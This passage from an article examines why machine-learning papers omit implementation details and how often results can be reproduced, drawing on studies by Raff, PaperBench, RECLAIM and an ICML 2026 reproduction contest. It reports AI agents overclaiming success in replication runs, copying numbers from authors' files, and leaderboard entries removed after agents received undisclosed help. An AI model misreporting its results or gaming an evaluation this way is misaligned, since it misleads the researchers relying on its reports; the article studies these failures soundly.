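The team removed OB-1 and Pilot from the ranking, though it invited Pilot's makers to resubmit, and set the scores of the affected ForgeCode trials to zero. On the leaderboard, all of these had looked like good results from a model and its scaffold. The team now requires a full record of every successful trial, because no one could tell from the score alone what the agent had been given.

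## Why authors leave the details out

The two companies that Terminal-Bench removed from its ranking explained how it had happened. Authors rarely explain even that much about the details they leave out, so readers usually have to infer their reasons from what is missing and where it turns up later.

The bird team, for example, could have had several reasons for not mentioning that it raised the learning rate slowly at the start of training. The script it copied may have already done this without the team noticing. The team may have run out of pages, or wanted reviewers to credit the whole gain to the new layer. Its employer may have forbidden it to publish the recipe. Or the student who wrote the script may have left before anyone wrote the step down. A rule that fixes one of these problems may not fix the others.

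### Not knowing which details matter

Much of the code behind a result comes from other people. When a team creates an Adam optimizer in PyTorch with a learning rate of 0.001, PyTorch fills in several other settings with default values. The team didn't choose these values, so it doesn't think to report them.

Inherited code has the same effect on a larger scale. The Orange Duck describes students who find that a paper "starts from" an earlier system, which is itself the latest in a chain of papers involving five years of one PhD student's work and thousands of lines of code that outsiders cannot get.

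Researchers also tend to build on the same few codebases. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted the acknowledgements of other repositories in code released with papers at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. The top fifth of the acknowledged repositories received 81.5% of the acknowledgements, so an unnoticed default in one of them can spread to many papers. Such a default can ruin a comparison if a team builds its method on one codebase and copies the baseline's score from a paper that used another.

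Authors sometimes leave out the cause of an improvement because they don't know it themselves. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complain that researchers too often propose many tweaks at once without proper ablations, when sometimes a single tweak produced the whole gain. Lipton and Steinhardt's best example is batch normalization, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a network. Its inventors said that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", which they never defined precisely. Later authors repeated this as a well-known fact, although some research suggests that it is wrong.

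If authors leave details out because they don't know which ones matter, those details should still be in the released code, and authors should omit useless details as readily as useful ones. PPO fits this fairly well. Its unreported details were in the released code, and one of them, value-function clipping, didn't help, so a team trying to hide its advantage would have had no reason to omit it.

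The Orange Duck takes the more relaxed view that many settings don't matter much. It compares them to the "Open Doors" button on London Underground trains, which tourists press and Londoners ignore because the doors open anyway. The essay argues that authors probably adjusted these settings to gain the last one or two percent, but that the system would have worked without the adjustment. This may be true, and it is reassuring to a student who only wants a working system. It is less so to someone comparing two methods, because the last one or two percent is often the entire improvement that a paper claims.

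### Space and readability

Even authors who know every detail cannot fit them all in a paper. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 48 bioinformatics programs that accompany published papers. On average, each had 19,134 lines of code in 681 functions. Hicsonmez and colleagues say that page limits commonly push implementation details out of the paper and into the code, and that newer designs are so complex that rebuilding them from the text has become difficult.

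Mathematical notation can still leave out details that an implementation needs. According to The Orange Duck, notation is meant first to be concise and to help people understand, and students wrongly assume that its main purpose is precision. GRPO's formula, for example, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which is zero whenever every response gets the same reward. Any working program has to handle this case, and the formula doesn't show how.

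Lack of space is a poor explanation for leaving out a detail that would take one sentence, as most of the nine details missing from the PPO paper would have. If space were the main cause, authors would cut the least important details first and move the rest to an appendix, where conferences usually set no page limit. Some authors do this.

Authors also find room for material that helps readers less than the omitted details would. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him, early in his PhD, that a paper needed more equations because they tend to convince reviewers of technical depth. The paper that introduced the Adam optimizer includes a theorem about convex problems, a simple class that excludes most neural networks. Other researchers later found an error in the proof. Lipton and Steinhardt call the theorem perhaps unnecessary in a paper about practical results.

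### What reviewers reward

Lipton and Steinhardt argue that peer review rewards technical novelty, while many improvements come from tuning, data preparation or applying an old method to a new problem. An author whose gain came from careful tuning therefore has an incentive to add a new component and credit the gain to it. One of their examples is the LSTM, which beat newer designs once researchers tuned it with the same care.

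Several other pressures may lead authors to leave details out. Most conferences review a paper only once, so a reviewer who rejects a flawed paper with strong results can't be sure the authors will fix it before submitting it elsewhere, and may decide that accepting it is the best option. The field has grown so fast that a smaller share of its reviewers are experienced, and inexperienced reviewers may be more likely to demand a new architecture. Investors have also sometimes funded a startup because of a single paper.

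Hicsonmez and colleagues write that, in their experience, it is increasingly difficult to publish a simple method, even one that beats the best existing results, because reviewers object to its "lack of technical novelty". Authors respond by making their methods artificially complex, which also makes them harder to reproduce.

Both accounts come from insiders, and neither measures how reviewers treat simple papers. Lipton and Steinhardt label their list of causes as speculation. To avoid singling out students, they took their bad examples mainly from their own papers and those of researchers they admire, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

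Pressure for novelty should produce omissions that favor the new method. Authors would describe and ablate the new component at length, mention the tuning briefly and neglect the baseline. The recommender papers with untuned baselines fit this pattern. But researchers who know their own method better and care more about it would produce the same pattern even if they never thought about reviewers. Either way, the omissions probably involve little dishonesty, because a team that expects its new idea to work has no strong reason to keep looking for other explanations once the score improves.

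### Trade secrets and legal risk

Companies may withhold details because they know those details matter. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for giving no details of the model's size, training data or training method. DAPO's designers were complaining about this kind of concealment. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets.

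The most systematic measure of company secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data. Seven companies filled in a report themselves. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public documents, with help from an AI agent. The average score was 40.69 out of 100:

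| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford CRFM, gave IBM 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. A company can publish a model's weights without being open about how it made the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, but they scored 32 and 26. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

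The average was 58 in 2024, but the drop is hard to interpret. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 are new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Fewer companies cooperated too, and a report compiled from public documents instead can miss things. Some companies clearly did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

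The index is also only a rough guide to undisclosed tricks. Just 3 of its 100 indicators cover training methods: the stages of training, the objective of each stage, and access to the code. A company can earn many more points by publishing its usage policies and incident-reporting procedures.

If secrecy is the cause, companies should disclose least where competitors or lawyers could use the information. Wan and colleagues found that training data and computing power were among the most opaque topics, which fits. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and a detailed list of data sources could help the next plaintiff. Yet no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. That figure would help a competitor little, but it could make the company's test scores look less impressive.

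Companies evidently have some choice about what they disclose, despite commercial pressure. One company that declined to take part told the researchers that this sort of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers, but the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses.

### Neglect

Some omissions have no motive. Apart from company secrecy, the excuses Hicsonmez and colleagues hear most for unreleased code are that nobody had time to clean it up or that the developer left. They reject both, arguing that if the code is a mess, the results may be too, and that cleaning it up should be part of the job, even for an intern who will leave in a few months.

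Xu and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they contacted some authors. They trained a model to judge whether a function in a program does what a sentence in the paper describes, and ran it on projects from recent issues of three bioinformatics journals. (The code links in five of the papers had already stopped working.) They then checked ten projects by hand and sorted the sentences that did not match the code by likely cause:

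| Likely cause | Share of mismatched sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authors considered the detail non-essential | 55% | The authors released the trained model but not the training code |
| Mistakes in development or release | 26.67% | The paper gives an image size of 256 × 256 pixels, and the code uses 112 × 112 |
| Limited resources | 18.33% | The code depends on a private server or an outside library |

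The study reports two explanations from authors. One paper described training a model with two loss terms, a standard one for yes-or-no predictions and another that gave extra weight to errors on known positive examples, but the public code contained only the standard term. The authors confirmed that they had uploaded an earlier version by mistake. Another paper described a step that filtered stretches of protein sequence, and its authors explained that this step ran on a server and was not part of the public code. Neither team seems to have been hiding anything, since both had described the missing parts in their papers.

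The 55% figure is much less reliable. It is the researchers' own interpretation, and they quote no author who called a detail non-essential. One of their examples is homology reduction, which removes near-duplicate sequences from the training data, but the paper it comes from calls this step "critical". Its authors may have run out of time or used a separate tool. The sample is also small, since the three percentages match 33, 16 and 11 sentences out of 60.

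The study looks for steps that a paper describes but its code leaves out, so it would miss undisclosed tricks, which appear only in the code. But the same carelessness can easily produce both kinds of error.

### The case for leaving things out

Every paper leaves things out, and one that listed every function in its code would be useless to most readers. Full documentation also takes time. Lipton and Steinhardt raise this objection to their own proposals, using the example of the AlexNet paper, which made neural networks famous for recognizing images. It combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later turned out to be unnecessary. But the result was so important, and the experiments so expensive, that ablations were perhaps not worth the wait. Some readers of their drafts compared research to training a network, where many quick, noisy steps usually reach a good result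 sooner than a few exact ones. Researchers can also specialize, with some inventing methods and others later working out which parts matter, as Huang and colleagues did for PPO.

Releasing code can do harm. The Orange Duck's author once heard from a student who had built a master's project on the author's untidy research code and could not finish it. Under the stress, the student cheated in an exam, was expelled and lost the right to stay in the country. This is an extreme case, and the author still thinks releasing code is almost always an excellent idea.

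Companies can also argue for withholding details because they paid for the experiments they used to find out which tricks work, and because a complete recipe might help somebody build a dangerous model.

Hicsonmez and colleagues argue against withholding code for commercial reasons. If a paper contains enough information for others to rebuild the method, withholding the code only delays competitors a little. If it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value because nobody can reproduce it.

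This is a good argument against withholding code, but "little scientific value" goes too far. Nobody could rebuild DeepSeek-R1 from its report, yet other researchers learned from it that reinforcement learning on a base model could work, and groups such as DAPO's then found their own way to do it. A result that outsiders cannot rebuild can still show that something is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about why it worked, and most papers that propose a method also make claims about why it works.

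Safety and trade secrets may justify withholding a training recipe, but they hardly justify withholding how many settings a team tried for its baseline or whether a score is the best of ten runs. Neither fact would help a competitor or a criminal much, and reporting them takes little space. Lipton and Steinhardt similarly note that many of their recommendations need only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. If an idea can't meet their standards, they would still rather see it published.

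### What a disclosure rule can reach

A conference or journal can require authors to disclose more, but how much this helps depends on why they left the details out.

| Cause | A rule that would help | What the rule would not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what matters | Publish every setting and software version, including defaults | Nobody learns which setting caused the gain |
| Space | Put the details in an appendix or a standard form | Few people read appendices |
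| Reward for novelty | Report the number of trials and runs for the new method and the baseline | Reviewers may still prefer a new idea to good tuning |
| Secrecy | Refuse papers that withhold the recipe | Companies can publish on their own websites |
| Neglect | Have somebody outside the team run the code | The code may run and still differ from the paper |

Space limits are the easiest cause to fix, because authors already have the information and only need somewhere to put it. Unreported default settings are nearly as easy, since a program can print all its settings without anyone judging which are important. Asking authors whether they reported all important details would not help with defaults, because authors who don't know about a trick will honestly answer yes.

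To reduce the pressure for novelty, reviewers need to judge papers differently. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. A paper that reports one simple idea that improves the score, along with two negative results, should then be rated above a paper that gets the same improvement from three ideas without ablations.

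Secrecy is the hardest reason to address, because a company that dislikes a conference's rules can skip the conference. Governments can apply more pressure, but there is little sign yet that this gets companies to disclose how they train their models. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on transparency than those that had not. Most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models, such as usage policies.

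## How often results can be reproduced

If authors often leave out details that matter, other researchers should often fail to reproduce the published results. Several teams have measured how often results can be reproduced, and their success rates range from about 8% to 86%. Some teams worked from the paper alone, while others ran the authors' code. They also used different standards. Under one, a paper passes if a single claim holds up, while another requires more than four-fifths of its claims to hold up.

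Failures are also hard to interpret. Suppose a second team rebuilds the bird classifier and gets 80.5% instead of the published 83.5%. The paper may have left out the slow start, the published score may be wrong (for example, because of a bug in the program that calculated it), or the second team may have made a mistake. Only the missing slow start is an undisclosed trick, and there is no way to tell from most of these studies how many of the failures have that cause.

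### Rebuilding 255 papers by hand

Edward Raff, a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, wrote a library of machine-learning algorithms and kept notes on the papers he tried to implement. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) analyzes his attempts at 255 papers published from 1984 to 2017. He left out any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded, so every attempt was an independent reimplementation. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

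Raff counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims with code he wrote himself. He was more lenient about numbers that depend on how efficient the code is. For example, if a paper reported that a method was 700 times faster, he accepted a result of 300 times faster. Where a paper ranked its method against others, he required at least 90% of the rankings to match. As a last resort, he accepted scores within 10% of the published ones.

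Under these rules, a result can count as reproduced even if the paper left out a trick that contributed to it. A replication of the bird paper could pass without the slow start, since 80.5% is within 10% of 83.5% and beats the baseline's 80.0%. The 63.5% measures how often a method works roughly as described. Readers could probably obtain the full published gain for a smaller share of papers.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which ones went with success. These are some of the results:

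| Feature of the paper | Relation to success |
|---|---|
| Readability | Raff succeeded with all 45 papers that he had to read only once, and with 117 of the other 210 |
| Hyperparameters | Papers that gave the settings, or explained how the authors chose them, did better |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the program) | Detailed outlines did well, and so did papers with none, but terse lists of steps did badly |
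| Equations | Papers with fewer equations per page did better |
| Computing power | Raff never succeeded with a paper that needed a cluster of computers |
| Released code | No significant relation |
| Year of publication | No significant relation |

Readability was the strongest predictor, but this is partly circular. Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he thought his implementation was complete, and a paper that is hard to implement will need more readings. The result for hyperparameters is more useful, because a reader can check whether a paper states them before trying to reproduce it. The result for equations is weaker (p = 0.004), and with 26 features tested, one or two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

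The least readable papers were about three to six pages shorter than the rest, which supports the idea that page limits cause details to be left out. Having an appendix made no significant difference to readability or to whether the results were reproduced.

In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Raff calls his 63.5% success rate a lower bound, because specialists might succeed where he failed. For example, he could not reproduce any of the Bayesian or fairness papers he tried, but he doesn't conclude that those fields are irreproducible. The rate for a typical new paper could be lower, however, because many of the papers he tried described well-known algorithms that other people had already rebuilt, and he could consult lecture notes about them.

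### How long replicators keep trying

Raff (2021), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, worked out how long 90 of his 162 successful reproductions took, using start dates from his reference manager and end dates from his code history. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8. Some took years, and the longest took four and a half, on and off. These are calendar days, so they include weeks when he was busy with something else.

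A success rate depends on how long the replicator keeps trying. Raff's rate would have been about 32% instead of 63.5% if he had abandoned every paper after 54 days, assuming the 72 successes without dates took about as long as the others.

Survival analysis is a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Raff used it to study how long a paper "survives" before somebody reproduces it. His basic model is

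λ(t | x) = exp(x · β) · λ₀(t)

Here λ(t | x) is the chance that a replicator succeeds on day t with a paper they have not yet reproduced. The paper's features are x, their weights are β, and λ₀(t) is a baseline that all papers share. If a feature has exp(β) = 2, success is twice as likely on any given day. The most readable papers had an exp(β) of 4.46 and the least readable 0.27, so success on any given day was more than 16 times as likely for the most readable papers as for the least readable.

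Raff had no record of how long he spent on his failed attempts, so he assumed 218.8 days for each. He got similar results when he assumed 53.5 days instead.

In a more flexible version of the model, papers published since 2005 took increasingly long to reproduce. In the earlier study, the year had no effect on whether Raff succeeded. Both can be true if newer papers are harder to reproduce but a persistent replicator eventually succeeds. One person's records can't show whether newer papers leave out more or describe more complicated methods.

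Papers with released code tended to take less time to reproduce, even though Raff never used the code. He suspects he tried harder when the code's release made him confident that the result was real.

### With the authors' data and code

Odd Erik Gundersen and colleagues tested how much access to the original code and data helps in reproducing results. For papers with only shared data, the team had to write the code and reproduced 5 of 15, fully or in part. For papers with both shared code and data, the team reproduced 6 of 7.

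The 33% and 86% figures come from very small samples, so their 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 15% to 58% and about 49% to 97%. If code made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance in about 6% of such studies. Researchers who release code may also be more careful in general, in which case the code explains only part of the gap.

This result is compatible with Raff's finding that releasing code doesn't predict success, because Raff never ran the code. Working code helps a replicator who uses it, but papers released with code do not seem to be clearer.

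### AI agents as replicators

AI agents have made it possible to attempt many more papers. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on reproducing 20 papers from ICML 2024, one of the field's main conferences, without the authors' code. The scoring guides, written with each paper's authors, contain 8,316 separately graded tasks, and a language model does most of the grading. The best agent tested had an average score of 21%.

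This 21% is not comparable with Raff's 63.5% because it is the average share of graded steps completed. An agent earns credit for writing part of the method correctly even if it never obtains the paper's result.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, set a standard closer to Raff's. They took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and chose one published number from each. It came from the cheapest experiment that still supported the paper's main claim. For one paper, the agent had to match an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The agent received the paper, a budget of computing time and whatever the authors had released. These were the best results among four agents:

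| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

The pattern resembles Gundersen's but is based on far more attempts. The gap between the top and bottom rows is probably not due to chance, but the gap between 41% and 27% could be. Salunkhe and colleagues picked equal numbers of papers for each row, but NeurIPS papers are not evenly divided among the rows. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, would succeed with about 30% of papers if its rates were weighted by how common each kind of release is.

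Stronger agents would probably do better. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and they ran each agent only once per paper. They note that recent models get nearly everything right on CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun released code. But CORE-Bench's designers had removed the papers that could not be reproduced, so the high scores show that agents can run working code but don't measure how many papers come with it.

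*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Replica, a project with 310 tasks made from 100 well-known papers. Each task hides one figure of results from an AI agent, which has an hour and one-seventh of a graphics processor to run the experiment and draw the figure. Many of the original experiments need much more than that, so the agent is told to run the most faithful smaller version. A language model then compares the attempt with the real figure and scores it on five criteria, including whether the agent tested what the paper describes and whether it cheated.

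Falck and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model, Faraday, on 242 of the tasks. On the other 68, it averaged 6% better than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% better than GPT-5.5. Faraday used GPT-5.5 as a coding tool, so the gain came from better decisions about which experiments to run. The judge uses the published figure as the correct answer, so the project measures how well agents replicate results, not how often published results can be reproduced.

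### Thousands of attempts on one conference

Few people replicate papers by hand and publish the results. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an annual event that became an official track of NeurIPS 2026, accepted 16 papers. By contrast, a contest on ICML 2026 papers covered 2,226 in 19 days.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran the contest with alphaXiv, which makes tools for reading and replicating papers. Participants assigned a paper to coding agents and published a logbook of the experiments. The goal was to reproduce the major claims of every paper at the conference, according to *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for the agents.

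An automated judge gave a verdict on each claim. Under the rules published by Hugging Face (2026), a participant earned 2 points for fully reproducing a claim, 2 for fully refuting it, and 1 for a small-scale test. Because refutations earned as much as reproductions, participants had no reason to prefer a positive result. But they could score only once per paper, so the fastest way to climb the leaderboard was probably to make low-effort attempts at many papers.

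SAI, a company co-founded by University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, checked a smaller set of papers from the same conference, the 168 that ICML selected for oral presentation out of 23,918 submissions. SAI's business is reviewing research papers, so it benefits if people believe that ordinary peer review misses a lot. Its system reads a paper, downloads the code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the results with the text. The contest figures come from Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, and the SAI figures come from *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

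| | Open contest | SAI's review |
|---|---|---|
| Replicators | 1,221 participants with coding agents | SAI's own system |
| Papers | 2,226 | 105 completed, out of 168 |
| Easier standard | 51% had at least one verified claim | 34 papers (32%) had more than 40% of their claims reproduced |
| Harder standard | 266 papers (12%) fully reproduced | 8 papers (8%) had more than 80% of their claims reproduced |

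The contest's two rates come from the same attempts and differ only in the standard. The organizers extracted 35,908 claims from the papers, about 16 per paper. If each claim in a 16-claim paper had a 4% chance of passing, independently of the others, nearly half of such papers would have at least one claim pass. If each had an 88% chance, about 13% would have all 16 pass. Claims in the same paper usually depend on each other, so the real chances differ, but neither 51% nor 12% is a good guide to a typical claim's chance of passing.

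The number of papers behind SAI's figures is uncertain. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reports the same 34 and 8 papers out of 92 that had at least five checkable claims, which would make the rate for the harder standard 9%. 程 also describes the remaining 58 papers as impossible to reproduce, which overstates the finding because a paper with a third of its claims reproduced would be among them.

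### When the replicator falls short

Some of these failures came from the replicator's limits. In SAI's review, SAI reproduced 28–30% of the claims in the median paper. The median rose to 42–50% when SAI excluded experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or did not have the hardware for. SAI estimated that rerunning a paper in full would cost a median of $8,900 at Google's cloud prices. The estimate was above $100,000 for 17 papers and close to $2.2 million for one. Salunkhe and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing small experiments. They capped each paper at 96 hours on a fast graphics processor, or $192 at the price they used.

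Their agents still failed most of the time, and money was not the reason. Failed runs used only 29% of their computing budget on average. Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and assign it one main outcome. It labeled 72 of the 400 runs as successes and the others as follows:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ran the method faithfully but missed the published number | 76 |
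| Rebuilt the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Could not install or build the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number that came with the authors' files | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The table lists 224 process failures, about two-thirds of the unsuccessful runs, along with 76 faithful attempts and some runs with no label. Most of the process failures look like the agent's fault, but some could trace back to the paper. An agent that rebuilds a method wrongly may have guessed at a setting the paper omitted, and the run would get the same label. For seven papers, the released files gave a setting that differed from the one in the paper, which makes it easier to measure the wrong thing.

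Agents also judge their own work unreliably. They claimed success in 128 runs, while independent grading, also by a language model, confirmed 73. One of the four agents claimed 43 successes when only 10 of its runs had succeeded. Another claimed 19 when it had 27, so discounting the claims wouldn't fix the problem. Three people graded the same runs without seeing the model's scores, and their verdicts mostly agreed with the model's.

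The ICML contest also produced poor replications. JIghomena, a participant in the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tried to reproduce a paper about how language models process very long texts. The logbook describes a substitute test, in which a commercial model was given ten mathematics problems. The model solved 30% of them, which is no evidence for or against the paper's method. Another logbook, in a collection on Hugging Face, concludes that a claim about identifying locations from images "does not reproduce at reduced scale". The claim might be false, or true only at full scale.

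The best sign of replicator error in the contest is that independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Teams replicating the same paper had the same text, so their disagreement must come from what they did with it. Some may have made mistakes, and others may have filled the same gap with different guesses, as in the earlier model where the shift D varies between replicators. The 242 are 11% of all the papers, but only a paper with more than one team can have a conflict, so the rate among those papers must be at least 11%.

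### When the claim is wrong

Failing to reproduce a result rarely proves that the paper is wrong. In the contest, 23% of the papers had at least one refuted or contested claim, but some of the refutations turned out to be mistaken. The organizers told their automated judge not to trust the logbooks' conclusions, and according to Salunkhe and colleagues, they rechecked every claimed refutation.

The confirmed errors included a flawed theorem about robustness and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler added to short texts. In another paper, the loss function in the theory did not match the one in the code. Several authors confirmed the findings and began to correct their papers. Abid's summary gives no count of confirmed errors, so the 23% can't be used to estimate how many papers are wrong.

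Some of the errors appeared only in longer experiments, which turned up counterexamples that short tests had missed. A small replication can therefore seem to confirm a false claim. This matters in a contest that awards points for small-scale tests, because a success in such a test is weaker evidence than the word "verified" suggests.

Raff rarely suspected that a result was false or came from seriously flawed code, even among the 93 papers he could not reproduce. But his study would not have caught every misleading claim, because he checked whether he could get the published results. A comparison with a badly tuned baseline can be reproducible and still mislead, as it was in the neural recommender papers whose models did worse than simple methods.

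The 76 faithful runs that missed the published number are the hardest to explain. Some of the papers may be wrong, the agent may have made an error that the grader didn't detect, or the result may vary with the seed or the hardware. Salunkhe and colleagues say they cannot separate these causes without having people reproduce the same papers. They decided against this because of the effort and the difficulty of confirming with every paper's authors what they had intended.

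### When the paper leaves something out

Falck and colleagues write that replication "typically illuminates details that were previously underspecified", because a paper is a compressed account of the research. They give this as their reason for training agents on replication, but they did not count the missing details. Their time limit also creates gaps that weren't in the original paper, because the agent has to decide how to shrink the experiment.

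Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers and emailed questions about 50 of them to their authors. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers (85%) whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 (4%) whose authors didn't. He succeeded with 139 of the other 205 (68%). He presumably wrote mostly when he was stuck, so the 4% is the success rate for difficult papers without help, and the 85% suggests that many of those papers were missing only a few facts that their authors knew.

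Some of this gap may have other causes. Authors with sound results may be more willing to answer questions, and a reply may have encouraged Raff to keep going. He did not record what the replies contained or why each attempt failed, but he later listed the main reasons for failure from memory: unclear notation, missing steps, gradients left for the reader to derive, and missing hyperparameters or other "minor" details that made a big difference. All four are faults in the paper's description, but Raff was judging his own failures, and someone who has spent months on a paper is unlikely to be neutral about whose fault they were.

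Salunkhe and colleagues' successful runs support the same conclusion. The agent ran the authors' own main program in 58 of the 73 successes and 160 of the 299 failures. The authors' programs contain details that the papers omit, so we would expect this difference if omissions were common, but also if rebuilding a method were simply hard. Two biases affect the comparison. All four models came out after the papers did, so an agent may have learned some of the released code during training. A run that starts the authors' program has also already got past the installation problems that ended many others.

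In SAI's review, one paper's main selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of the base model's parameters, but the model its authors released was made by training 6.31%, about eight times as many. Another paper presented a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but the released code contained neither the judge nor any script to calculate the scores. Four other papers depended on models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments even with a perfect description.

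Neither example proves misconduct, and the 0.77% may describe a different version of the model from the one released. Missing or mismatched code seems to be common in papers at these conferences. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, found the same kinds of problem when they compared papers with their code. SAI could find the mismatch in the number of trained parameters only because the model had been released. With only the paper, a replicator who trained 0.77% of the parameters and got a worse score would have had no way to find out why.

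## What released code reveals and what it still hides

Released code can reveal more than a released model, because it often contains steps that the paper leaves out. But a trick that nobody mentions is hard to find among thousands of lines of code, and many authors release only some of the code behind their results.

### Comparing papers with their code

To find a discrepancy between a paper and its code, somebody has to read the two side by side. For the SciCoQA dataset, released in January 2026, Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected discrepancies that other people had already noticed. Some came from GitHub, where most researchers post their code and users can report problems as "issues". The rest came from reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published paper.

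Researchers gathered 10,636 GitHub issues from 1,890 code repositories linked to papers. A language model picked out 232 that seemed to describe a discrepancy between a paper and its code, and the researchers read those and kept 59. They found another 65 discrepancies in 171 reproducibility reports. Two stronger models then checked each case against the paper and the code, which left 92 discrepancies in 72 papers.

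In one example from the dataset, the paper describes a network that multiplies its signals by a number σ and then adds a number μ. The code first passes both numbers through a sigmoid, a step the paper doesn't mention, which maps any value to between 0 and 1. As a result, the multiplication can only shrink a signal, and the addition can never subtract from it.

Most undisclosed tricks are what Baumgärtner and Gurevych call paper omissions, where the code has a critical component that the paper doesn't mention. These made up half of the cases from the reproducibility reports but only about a tenth of those from GitHub, probably because people who open issues are mostly trying to run the code. Code that includes the trick works for them, so they have no reason to report the omission.

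Baumgärtner and Gurevych then gave 22 language models each paper with its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the 92 real cases. For a larger test, the researchers had GPT-5 plant 543 discrepancies in 204 other repositories. GPT-5 itself found 70.0% of these, perhaps partly because it had planted them. Newer models would probably do better on both sets.

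Paper omissions, where the code does something the paper doesn't describe, were the hardest type to find. When a paper describes a step, a model can search the code for it. To find an omission, the model has to decide which of the many undescribed lines of code matter, and most of them are routine programming.

The discrepancies that the models reported beyond the known cases were often correct. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked those from 20 papers by hand and confirmed 94.1% of the ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67.0% of the ones from GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller model. Including the known cases, the total was 129 discrepancies, or more than six per paper. Each of the three models tested found only 41–56% of them.

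Iversen and colleagues built an agent, AuditOwl, that retrieves a paper's code and compares it with the paper's claims. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025, and it could retrieve code for 87. After a second pass that tried to refute every finding, 609 discrepancies remained, with a median of 7 per paper, and the agent rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most were missing code or conflicts between text and code. AuditOwl found the code that had produced every result it traced for only 8% of the papers, so "code available" usually means that only part of a paper's code is available.

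Eleven machine-learning researchers then judged 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They called 1.7% incorrect and 10.0% either incorrect or trivial. This is good evidence that the discrepancies are real, but the researchers did not measure how many AuditOwl had missed. The SciCoQA results suggest that it could have missed many.

An agent's count of flaws is much less reliable without a human check. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models caught nearly every flaw planted in a set of statistical scripts, but also flagged 17–50% of the correct scripts.

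In the ReproBridge study, which supplied the error model used earlier, Wang and colleagues' agents found 238 contradictions in 36 papers from ICML 2026, again between six and seven per paper. The agreement is partly coincidence, since Iversen and colleagues counted missing code and Wang and colleagues did not. Nobody checked these 238 by hand either. The most common kinds involved hyperparameters (41), the objective that training optimizes (41) and the data (40). In one case, the code squares a distance that the paper describes as unsquared, which changes how strongly large errors affect training. Wang and colleagues point out that a discrepancy like this might change the final score a lot or hardly at all, and that finding out requires a controlled experiment.

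### The problems that users report

GitHub issues also show which problems people run into when they try to reproduce results. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started with 12,686 papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026 and kept the 1,149 whose repositories had at least one issue about reproducing the results. These papers had 7,553 such issues. The counts don't show how common problems are, because the study kept only papers with complaints, and a repository without complaints may just have no users.

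They sorted the issues into four categories:

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediate crash | The program fails at startup, for example because a library is missing |
| Late crash | The program fails partway through, for example by running out of memory |
| Silent wrong number | The program finishes, but the score disagrees with the paper's |
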